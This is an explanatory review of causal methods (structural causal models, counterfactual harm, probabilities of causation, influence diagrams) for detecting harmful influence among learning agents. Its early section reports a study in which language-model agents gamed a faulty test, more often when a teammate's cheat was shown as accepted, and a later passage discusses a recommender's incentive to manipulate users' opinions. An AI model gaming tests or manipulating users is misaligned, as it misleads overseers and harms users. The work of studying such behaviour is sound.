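# Causal methods for detecting unintended influence and harmful side effects in multi-agent learning systems

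## The problem and the causal tools it needs

Multi-agent learning is machine learning with several agents in one environment. An agent here is a system that would choose different actions if its actions had different consequences. It chooses them by a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action based on what the agent observes. Examples include warehouse robots, adaptive traffic lights and teams of language models that write software together. Developers may train the policies together from the start or train them separately, in which case the agents first interact when they are in use.

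In a shared environment, influence is any change in one agent's behaviour that another agent's action causes, whether good or bad. Most influence is unobjectionable, and some is intended, as when designers want a robot to slow down to let another pass. Influence becomes a problem when an agent pursuing its own goal endangers another agent, or damages something that neither agent's objective includes, without anyone having intended it. The reward signal may not reflect such an effect. Detecting it requires working out what would have happened if the first agent had acted differently, which is a causal question.

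This question has become more important as language-model agents have begun to work in teams. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (early 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "relatively rare" and warned that developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact. Such teams are now common in software work, and in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid measured how a teammate's behavior affects an agent. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to game it. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The rate rose to 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", but was 4% when the record showed only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, so testing a single agent would have missed the effect. One of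 the six commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Suppose a warehouse log shows that whenever robot A parks in an aisle, robot B tends to take a ramp instead. A may be driving B out of the aisle. But a spilled pallet would explain the log equally well if it made A stop and B avoid the aisle, and B would then have taken the ramp even without A there. This is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things vary together though neither causes the other, or distorts the apparent size of a real effect.

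Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the human version of the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or met through a love of roller-coasters that comes from the same thrill-seeking trait. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which makes jumping sensible. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influenced him. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when hidden traits shape both who befriends whom and how each person behaves, no amount of observation alone can separate influence from similarity. Separating them requires strong assumptions about the form of the process, or measurements that capture the hidden traits.

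Learning agents are, if anything, a harder case. Two agents built on the same base model already resemble each other, so when both pick up the same bad habit, the log is equally consistent with one copying the other and with both inheriting it from the base model. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* (Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2025) also points out that several agents learning at once make the environment non-stationary. For any one agent, the same action in the same state can lead to different results later because the other agents have updated their policies. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate one agent's influence from the effects of all the agents' learning.

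### Structural causal models and interventions

To state the rival explanations precisely, researchers mostly use the structural causal model, a tool associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term:

X_i = f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i)

The noise terms U_i represent everything the model leaves out, and their probability distribution supplies all the randomness. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine every other variable. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these equations with scurvy among sailors. Eating fruit raises the intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. Because fruit affects scurvy only through vitamin C, the equation for scurvy includes vitamin C but not fruit.

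An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, it replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Observing that X = x is different, because sailors who happen to eat fruit may differ from their shipmates in many other ways, whereas do(fruit) describes a ship on which everyone has to eat it.

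Observed outcome rates can rank two actions in the opposite order from the rates under intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are spread evenly. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is better for any positive Δ. Take Δ = 0.1. The clinic's records show no recoveries on treatment 0, since only the oldest patients get it, and a recovery rate of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 on treatment 1. Yet the recovery rate is 0.4 under do(treatment 0) and 0.3 under do(treatment 1). Anyone who chooses the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate therefore chooses the worse one, and an auditor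 who relies on robot logs runs the same risk.

### The parked robot

The parked robot example and its numbers are invented. Robot A either parks in an aisle (a = 1) or does not (a = 0). Robot B then takes a ramp with probability 0.8 if A parks and 0.1 if not; otherwise B drives down the aisle. On the ramp, B is damaged with probability 0.25, whatever A does. In the aisle, the probability of damage is 0.10 if A is parked there and 0.05 if not.

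To get the damage rate under each intervention, weight the risk on each route by the chance that B takes it:

P(damage | do(a = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22

P(damage | do(a = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.025 + 0.045 = 0.07

Parking roughly triples the risk of damage to B, raising it by 0.15. This difference is the total effect of parking on damage to B, defined as the probability of the outcome under one action minus its probability under a reference action.

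The total combines the extra danger in a narrowed aisle with the effect of B's decision to go up the ramp. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of the same mixture, in which an AI suggests a treatment for a patient with sepsis and a clinician may override it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have responded differently. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that occurs through the responses of chosen other agents.

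### Counterfactuals and the three levels of question

The figure of 0.15 describes what parking does on average, but after an accident we also want to know what difference it made in that case. Suppose A parked, B took the ramp, and B was damaged. Whether B would have escaped damage if A had not parked is a counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened in the same case, with the same noise, had one thing been different. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure for answering such questions in three steps. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the noise values, action makes the intervention, and prediction runs the equations forward with the updated noise.

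For the robots, this requires equations, because probabilities alone don't determine which noise stays the same. A number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines B's route. B takes the ramp if u is below 0.8 when A is parked, or below 0.1 when it isn't. A second number v, drawn the same way, determines the damage, which occurs if v is below 0.25 on the ramp, 0.10 in the aisle with A parked there, or 0.05 in the aisle without A.

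- Abduction: B took the ramp with A parked, so u lies below 0.8. B suffered damage there, so v lies below 0.25.
- Action: set a = 0.
- Prediction: B still takes the ramp if u is below 0.1, which has probability 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and the damage then happens again. With probability 0.875 B stays in the aisle, where damage requires v below 0.05, and that has probability 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

The chance that B would have suffered damage anyway is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.30, so B would have avoided it with probability 0.70.

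If the ramp and the aisle instead have independent damage numbers, damage on the ramp no longer affects the estimated risk in the aisle. Every probability specified in the example stays the same, but the risk in the empty aisle is now 0.05. The chance of damage anyway is therefore 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.05, or about 0.17, and B would have escaped with probability 0.83. No experiment on the robots can show whether 0.70 or 0.83 is correct, because no run shows B both on the ramp and in the aisle on the same occasion.

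The two versions disagree only about single cases. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that counterfactual answers, averaged over the runs that a model generates, equal the interventional answer. Both versions give the same damage rate for a = 0, 0.07, when averaged over all runs with A parked. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to a designer who wants to know whether to let A park, but it does matter for assigning blame for one crash or computing counterfactual harm (how much better off the affected party would have been under a default action, counting only cases where it would have been better off).

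Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts these questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues match with three activities: seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Question about the robots | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How often does damage to B occur on runs where A parks? | Records |
| Intervention (doing) | How often would B suffer damage if someone made A park? | An experiment, or records plus causal assumptions |
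| Counterfactual (imagining) | B suffered damage on this run, with A parked. Would it have done so anyway? | Knowledge of the equations and the noise, or assumptions that stand in for it |

Interventional questions usually concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern the past, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes. Answering a question at any level of the hierarchy takes information from that level or a higher one, and more data from lower levels is not a substitute. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem, proved by Bareinboim and others in 2022, that observational data leave interventional and counterfactual answers underdetermined for almost all structural causal models. An answer is identifiable when the available data and assumptions allow only one, so that any two models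 with the same causal graph and the same observed distribution agree on it. An auditor who has only records must therefore add assumptions that the records do not supply, and be ready to defend them.

### From a multi-agent decision process to a causal model

Real agents act many times over, so the model needs a time index. The usual description is a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, every agent picks an action by its policy, and the state and the actions together fix the probabilities of the next state. Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this into a structural causal model with one equation for each state and one for each action:

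S_0 = f(U_{S,0})

S_t = f(S_{t−1}, A_{1,t−1}, …, A_{n,t−1}, U_{S,t})

A_{i,t} = f_i(S_t, U_{i,t})

Agent i's policy is the function f_i together with its noise. We can trace influence through the equations by hand. A's action enters the next state, and that state enters B's next action. In the parked robot example, the parking is A's action, the blocked aisle is part of the new state, B's choice of route is its next action, and the damage is part of the state that follows.

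Buesing and colleagues showed for a single agent that such a rewriting always exists, even if the agent sees only part of the state and acts on its history of observations. The result carries over to several agents. The rewriting uses the same method that turned B's probability of 0.8 into a random number and a threshold. Replacing one policy with another is then an intervention on the action equations. However, the rewriting may not be unique. The two versions of the parked robot, for example, fit the same probabilities but give different answers about the crash. The construction by Triantafyllou and colleagues also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. A spilled pallet that stops A and diverts B violates that assumption unless the state includes the spill.

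When agents learn, do(a = 1) is ambiguous until we specify whether the other agents can adapt. In their work on games, Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and pre-policy if it comes before, so that the agents know of it and can choose accordingly. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes post-policy interventions as happening without the agents' awareness. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 describe B's current policy, so 0.15 is a post-policy effect. If A parked in the aisle every day for a month while B went on learning, B might learn to avoid the ramp, which would change the effect of parking. An audit with frozen policies can therefore give a different result from one with training still running, even if both are correct.

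### The claim that causality makes multi-agent learning safer

In *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021) make a general case for applying these tools to agents that learn together by trial and error from rewards. They argue that causality can improve safety, interpretability and robustness, and provide strong theoretical guarantees about emergent behaviour.

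Their paper gives someone who wants to detect harm a notation and a list of research directions. Its main technical step is to rewrite a two-agent decision process as a causal model, with the state equation S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A¹_t, A²_t, U_t), and mark which variables the agents share. Its example has four traffic-light controllers at linked intersections, each of which sees only the traffic on adjacent roads. Intersection 1 shares observations with 2 and with 3, but 2 and 3 share none with each other. The paper contains no algorithm, no experiment, no theorem about emergent behaviour, no measure of harm, and no procedure for detecting from a log or a simulator that one agent changed another.

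Grimbly and colleagues also concentrate on the case where all agents share one reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Damage to B would count only if the shared reward included it. These limits are reasonable in a short review of open problems, but they leave the claim about safety as a conjecture.

Four years later, Briglia and colleagues still found causal reasoning in multi-agent learning "mostly unexplored". Their system learns a separate causal model for each agent from that agent's observations, actions and rewards, then blocks actions for which the model predicts poor rewards. They tested it with three learning algorithms in three scenarios and got mixed results. Each model links one agent's actions only to that agent's observations and rewards, so it does not represent what A does to B. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) comes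 closer to the problem. It proves that, under a certain condition, the effects of interventions can be recovered from records of several agents even though their strategic motives are hidden, and it reports experiments in three coordination tasks. Its main aim is learning that still works when the surrounding agents behave in unfamiliar ways, and it mentions fault attribution as a possible use.

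## Choosing what counts as harm

A's parking raises the rate of damage to B from 0.07 to 0.22. Whether that counts as harm, and how much, depends on what A should have done instead and on whether good outcomes for B on some runs can offset bad outcomes on others. An auditor has to settle both questions before measuring harm, because different answers lead to different verdicts on the same robots.

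### Why outcome rates cannot define harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. Treatment 1 therefore harms nobody, and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

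The idea behind this comparison is what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To turn it into a number, Richens and colleagues add a utility function U, which scores how good each outcome is for the affected party, and a default action ā, with which they compare the actual action a. If a led to the outcome y, then, leaving out the background circumstances, the harm is

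h(a, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case. The formula weights each possible outcome y* by its counterfactual probability, given what actually happened. The max sets the difference to zero wherever the default would have been no better, so cases in which the action helped can't offset cases in which it hurt. Benefit, b, has the same form with the two utilities swapped. On average, the two quantities satisfy

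E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, each treatment raises expected utility by 0.3 compared with no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, and will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal increase in benefit.

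To change this, Richens and colleagues propose a harm-penalised objective, V = U − λh, where λ sets the extra weight on harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. They applied the objective to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Lowering the dose enough to reduce the average effect by 2% cut expected harm by 90%. The 90% figure depends on the model's equations as well as the trial data.

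Penalising bad outcomes more heavily does not reliably prevent harm without counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can add a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, however strong the penalty. Instead, it scales the investment up or down, or cancels it, because the variance includes swings that the market would have caused anyway. They also prove that if the utilities of the default and two other actions overlap, then for any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can select an action that does more harm for no more utility. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome rates but different amounts of harm. The objective ranks the actions the same way in all of them, so its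 ranking must be wrong in at least one. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur in practice.

### The causal account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which they judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome leaves that person below the default utility.
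- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here refers to actual causation as Halpern and Pearl define it. An action causes an outcome if the alternative would have led to a different outcome, either with nothing held fixed or with some facts of the case held at their actual values. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse with nothing held fixed.

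Their main example is a self-driving car that steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle. This injures the driver, Bob, but a collision would have injured him more. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve. The swerve therefore harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because the actual alternative was the collision. Bob, however, thinks the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The swerve was simply a benefit under the formula of Richens and colleagues, with "do nothing" as the default.

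### Pre-emption, withheld help and fair competition

Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the basic formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues instead measure harm along chosen causal paths, removing Alice's theft while keeping Eve's actual behaviour, which was not to steal. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion, since their definition allows Eve's inaction to stay fixed. Pre-emption matters in multi-agent systems because one agent can often substitute for another. If a third robot, C, would have blocked the aisle whenever A did not, a plain comparison of outcomes would attribute no harm to A.

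Beckers and colleagues object that having to choose the paths lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues think the choice is unavoidable. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two examples have the same causal model, yet intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the robbery. Richens and colleagues also argue that searching over every set of fixed facts finds too much harm. For example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The officer's decision made no difference, but it counts as harm if we hold fixed that the other sniper never fired. An auditor who prefers to choose paths can limit tailoring by choosing them before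 looking at the results.

Withheld help is easier to judge. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, few people would say she harmed him. If the default action is giving nothing, the harm is zero because that is what she did. There is also no harm if the default utility is Bob's utility without the clubs, since he isn't below it. Both accounts count her decision as harm if Bob had already paid for the clubs. Beckers and colleagues similarly count leaving a waiter no tip as harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The norm comes from outside the causal model in either account, so a robot that could have moved a pallet out of B's way, and didn't, harmed B only if moving pallets was part of its job.

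Now suppose that A and B both want the last charging bay, which the rules give to the robot with the lower battery. A wins honestly and B runs flat. If the default is that A stays out of the contest, A harmed B. With honest reporting as the default, A did no harm, but a win by a false report would count as harm whenever B would have won an honest contest, which seems right.

A default utility is harder to apply here. If B's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then with a default of 0 even cheating does B no harm, because B's utility can't fall below the default. With any higher default, A's honest win also counts as harm, as long as staying out is one of A's alternatives. Removing that alternative from the model restores the distinction between winning honestly and cheating, but the moral judgement then depends on which options the modeller lists. Whether A intended B to lose makes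 no difference in either account.

### How the default decides the verdict

For the parked robot, the harm is at least 0.15 if the default is not to park, and exactly zero if the default is to park. The zero is correct but uninformative, because the default and the robot's actual behavior are the same.

Beckers and colleagues regard this as a defect. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has plainly harmed the patient, yet the calculated harm is zero if the guideline treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and choosing it doesn't imply that the default action is harmless. One would compare a drug with no treatment to measure its harm, but compare a doctor's treatment with what the guidelines required to judge negligence. This answer is fair, but it makes a harm figure in an audit report meaningless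 unless the default is stated beside it. Designers of penalties for side effects face the same choice when they pick a baseline.

Changing the default from one comparison to the next also causes problems. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Share of patients at each rank |
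|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 at rank 1, 5/6 at rank 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 at rank 2, 1/2 at rank 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 at rank 3, 1/6 at rank 6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A clinic that switches treatments whenever the switch helps at least as many patients as it hurts could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

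Sawant and Stensrud conclude that harm should mean lower expected utility than the standard treatment, which always gives a consistent ranking once the utilities are fixed. Under this definition, however, the two treatments with equal recovery rates are again indistinguishable. Their example also depends on counting how many patients lose while ignoring how much, and on a default that changes between comparisons. The harm-penalised objective, with one fixed default, gives each option a single score, so its rankings can't be circular. If each new release of a robot policy is tested only against the previous one, every release could pass while the fleet ends up doing more harm than it did at the start. Also testing each release against one fixed old release would reveal this.

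### Harm to several parties

Richens and colleagues give their main definitions for one agent acting on one party, whose utility is U. When that party is a learning agent, its reward may be a poor choice for U, though it seems the natural one. If B is rewarded only for deliveries, a dent that doesn't slow it down won't lower its reward. The owner's repair bill would be a better measure of the harm. Beckers and colleagues likewise don't require utility to reflect the affected party's own preferences, and suggest that a parent's view of what is good for a child may sometimes be the right one to use.

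When an action affects several parties, the measured harm can depend on whether we add up their utilities before or after comparing with the default. Suppose that on some run A's parking lowers B's utility by one unit and raises C's by one unit, relative to the default. Adding first cancels B's loss against C's gain and shows no harm, whereas comparing first records one unit of harm to B and one unit of benefit to C.

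Beckers and colleagues give a starker case, in which someone must choose which of two children will live. If a single utility covers both children, the two choices are equally good, so comparing them shows no harm. The choice does strict harm under the causal account, because if we hold the saved child's survival fixed, the other choice would have saved both. Scoring each child separately would also show the harm, without holding anything fixed. But Beckers and colleagues doubt that individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, should always be added up when many people are at risk.

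Causal measures of harm also depend on whose causal model they use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a "causal harm gap" as the chance, under an AI system's own internal model, that a decision would lead to a harmful outcome in cases where a baseline decision led to a harmless one. An agent whose internal model is wrong could score well on this measure and still do a lot of damage.

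### What data can establish about harm

Whatever the default, harm in a single case depends on two outcomes of which only one ever occurs. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out what experiments can establish all the same. Write p₁ for the damage rate when A parks and p₀ for the rate when it doesn't. The probability that parking harms B, meaning that B suffers damage if A parks and would not otherwise, satisfies

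max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ P(harm) ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

With rates of 0.22 and 0.07, the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.22. At the lower end, every run that would damage B without A's parking would also damage B with it. At the upper end, parking prevents damage on the 7% of runs where B would otherwise suffer it and causes damage on a separate 22%. The two rates alone can't narrow the range further.

Assuming monotonicity, which here means that parking never prevents damage, fixes the probability of harm at p₁ − p₀ = 0.15. This assumption holds in one of the two sets of equations for the robots, where a single random number governs damage on both routes. In the other set, the ramp and the aisle have independent damage numbers, so A's parking sometimes sends B safely up the ramp on a run when B would have been damaged in the aisle. Parking then harms B on about 17.6% of runs and protects it on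 about 2.6%, and the difference is again 0.15. Monotonicity can therefore fail even though parking makes damage more likely on average. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check based on the fact that, under monotonicity, the damage rate in ordinary operation must lie between the two experimental rates. The check can rule out monotonicity but can't prove it.

The same reasoning applies after an accident. If A parked, B suffered damage, and nothing else influenced both events, the probability that B would have escaped damage if A had not parked is at least 1 − 0.07/0.22, or about 0.68. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when exposure more than doubles a risk, which guarantees that this probability exceeds one half. A's parking would meet that standard even though the exact probability is unknown.

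A designer who wants to penalise harm needs only the upper bound. Richens and colleagues point out that substituting it for the unknown harm guarantees at least the intended degree of caution. If B loses one unit when damage occurs, the designer would penalise A by 0.22λ for parking. The agent may then avoid some harmless actions, and the wider the bounds, the more of them it will avoid.

Bounds on the fraction of users harmed are often very wide. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website test in which half of users click on both the old page and the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and caused the other half to start. Kallus proves that the fraction harmed is identifiable only in degenerate cases, such as when a user's recorded traits fully determine their response to one of the two pages.

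But recorded traits can narrow the range. Suppose that half of the users click 90% of the time on either page and the rest click 10% of the time. At most 10% of each group can have lost out, so the upper bound falls from 50% to 10%. Traits help less for a rare outcome such as damage to B, because a recorded trait lowers the upper bound only if it identifies runs in which the two damage rates add up to more than 1. It can still raise the lower bound by identifying runs in which parking protects B. Kallus also assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome, an assumption that robots sharing an aisle will often violate.

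Some conditions occur too rarely for their rates to be estimated well. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes training a model on groups with plenty of data to predict the bounds for groups with little data. A predicted bound can be wrong, so it lacks the guarantee of a bound computed from known rates.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a case in which one agent limits another's choices. Software makes a person choose an image's label from a shortlist. This can raise accuracy on average, but it does harm whenever the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the list. The paper assumes that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one, provided the correct label stays on it. Harm then occurs exactly when a person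 who would have been right alone gets a list without the correct label, so one can count such cases before anyone uses the software.

No experiment can verify this assumption about individual answers. A weaker version that concerns only success rates can be tested, but the bounds it gives are often far apart. Under the stronger assumption, the most accurate shortlists in tests on noisy images exceeded a 1% limit on harm. Data from 2,751 people who worked with the shortlists showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

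Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the penalty to decisions over many steps, with either a fixed reference action or a whole reference policy as the default. They get a single figure for harm by assuming how strongly one patient's outcomes under two actions go together. If the outcomes follow normal distributions with means r and standard deviations σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

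P(harm) = Φ((r_ā − r_a) / √(σ_a² + σ_ā² − 2ρσ_aσ_ā))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Data can't reveal ρ, so they recommend trying a range of values. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy trained without the penalty had a harm rate of 0.268 and an average outcome score of 6.06. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 0.065 and 0.130 and the score to between 4.90 and 5.70, depending on λ and ρ. Oddly, the harm rate of the unpenalised policy is the same for every ρ, although the formula makes harm depend on ρ. This suggests that they varied ρ in training but not in scoring, in which case the results don't show how uncertain the harm rates themselves are.

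### Harm by several agents together

The methods above assess one agent's action at a time. Since 2025, researchers have begun to extend the definitions to groups. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation with a standard model of games. In this model, every agent picks a move at each state, and a strategy maps the history of states to the next move. Researchers can then ask which agent caused an outcome, such as the absence of a collision.

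*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent AI systems, measures an agent's effect by rerunning a recorded failure without that agent and letting the others adapt. If agents A and C would each block the aisle in the other's absence, removing only one changes nothing, so both have an effect near zero, even though removing both prevents the damage. *HANSARD* therefore adds a "contingent effect", for which the investigator holds chosen events at their recorded values. If C's recorded inaction is held fixed, removing A prevents the damage, so A's contingent effect is large.

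A further measure compares the harm that removing all the agents would prevent with the harm that removing them one at a time would prevent. A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. A value of zero or below means the opposite, as in a pipeline where any one agent could have stopped the failure. This measure describes only the group, so an investigator who wants to divide the blame among the agents needs the contingent effect. That effect depends on which events the investigator holds fixed, just as path-specific harm depends on the choice of paths.

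## Checking a design for incentives to influence other agents

Measuring harm takes experiments or records. A designer who has only a plan for the robots and a formula for their rewards can still answer the narrower question of whether A could raise its own reward by changing what B does. If it could, A has an incentive to influence B. Such incentives matter because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Designers can look for them in a diagram before they train anything.

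### Drawing the diagram

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Chance nodes represent facts that no agent in the model chooses, such as whether a pallet has spilled. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent agents' choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, represent what each agent's training maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before choosing.

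Missing information links also matter. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and an automated system decides whether to hire the worker. Their diagram has an arrow from education to the hiring decision but none from temperament, because the system can't observe temperament.

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, usually shown by colour. If all the arrows are causal, so that the diagram can also be used to predict the effects of interventions, Hammond and colleagues call the model a causal game. A decision node has no equation until its agent adopts a policy. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model.

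The diagram for the parked robot has two decisions, whether A parks and which route B takes. B sees whether A is parked, so an information link runs from A's decision to B's. Both decisions have arrows to a chance node for damage, which has an arrow to B's utility node. Whether A has an incentive to influence B depends on which arrows lead into A's utility node.

### The path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X when influencing X is a means to its own utility. Suppose the agent could pick one decision for its effect on X and another for its effect on everything else. The incentive exists if the choice made for X would matter. Formally, given what the agent observes, every optimal policy must satisfy

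E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. U_{X_d} is the agent's utility when X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else follows the agent's actual decision.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to the agent's own utility. If the decision can't affect X, or X can't affect the utility, replacing X by X_d doesn't change the utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, they construct equations that produce the incentive.

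If the diagram has no path, therefore, no equations that fit it can create the incentive. When there is a path, some equations that fit the diagram would create the incentive, but the real system may have different ones.

The theorem covers one decision by one agent. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the analyst can fix its later policies in advance or treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. The analyst must also fix the other agents' policies. Once B's policy is fixed, B's route becomes a chance node, and B takes the ramp with probability 0.8 if A parks and 0.1 if not.

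Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For example, posts that stir strong emotions could make a user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the causal path from posts to reward through the user's changed opinions.

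### Two versions of the parked robot

In the first version, B's departure speeds up A's delivery. Suppose that A earns 10 points if B leaves the aisle and 6 if B stays, and that parking costs A 1 point in lost time. A's expected reward is then

park: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2

don't park: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4

The diagram has a path from parking, through B's route, to A's reward. We can test whether these numbers create an incentive to influence B by keeping A parked but letting B choose its route as if A were not there. A's expected reward then falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 5.4. Displacing B is therefore worth 2.8 points to A, and without that gain A would do better not to park, so the incentive is real.

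Even in this version, the damage to B is a side effect, because it is not on any path to A's reward. A does gain from B's absence, so the influence that leads to the damage is not a side effect.

In the second version, A's reward depends only on its own loading time, and parking saves it 1 point. No arrow leads from B's route to A's reward, so A has no incentive to displace B. But A still parks, B still takes the ramp 80% of the time, and the damage rate is still 0.22. A design can therefore pass the test and cause as much harm as one that fails it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects of this kind from their definition.

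Conversely, a design can fail the test without doing any harm. If A lost 3 points by parking in the first version, it would score 6.2 by parking and 6.4 by not parking, so its best policy would be to leave B alone. A would still have the incentive under the formal definition, because it would gain if it could move B without losing points, and it might later discover a way to move B that loses fewer points. If B's departure saved A time on half of runs and delayed it equally on the others, the incentive would vanish but the path would remain.

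The test also does not show the direction of an incentive. If the designer of the second version subtracts points from A's reward whenever B suffers damage, this creates a path from parking, through B's route and the damage, to A's reward. The test then flags B's route, even though the new incentive is to keep B off the ramp. The path identifies an incentive to examine, but the designer needs numbers or an experiment to judge whether it is dangerous.

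### When the other agents are strategic

Freezing B's policy makes sense only if B will not adapt. If B is also learning, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own, and a game may have several.

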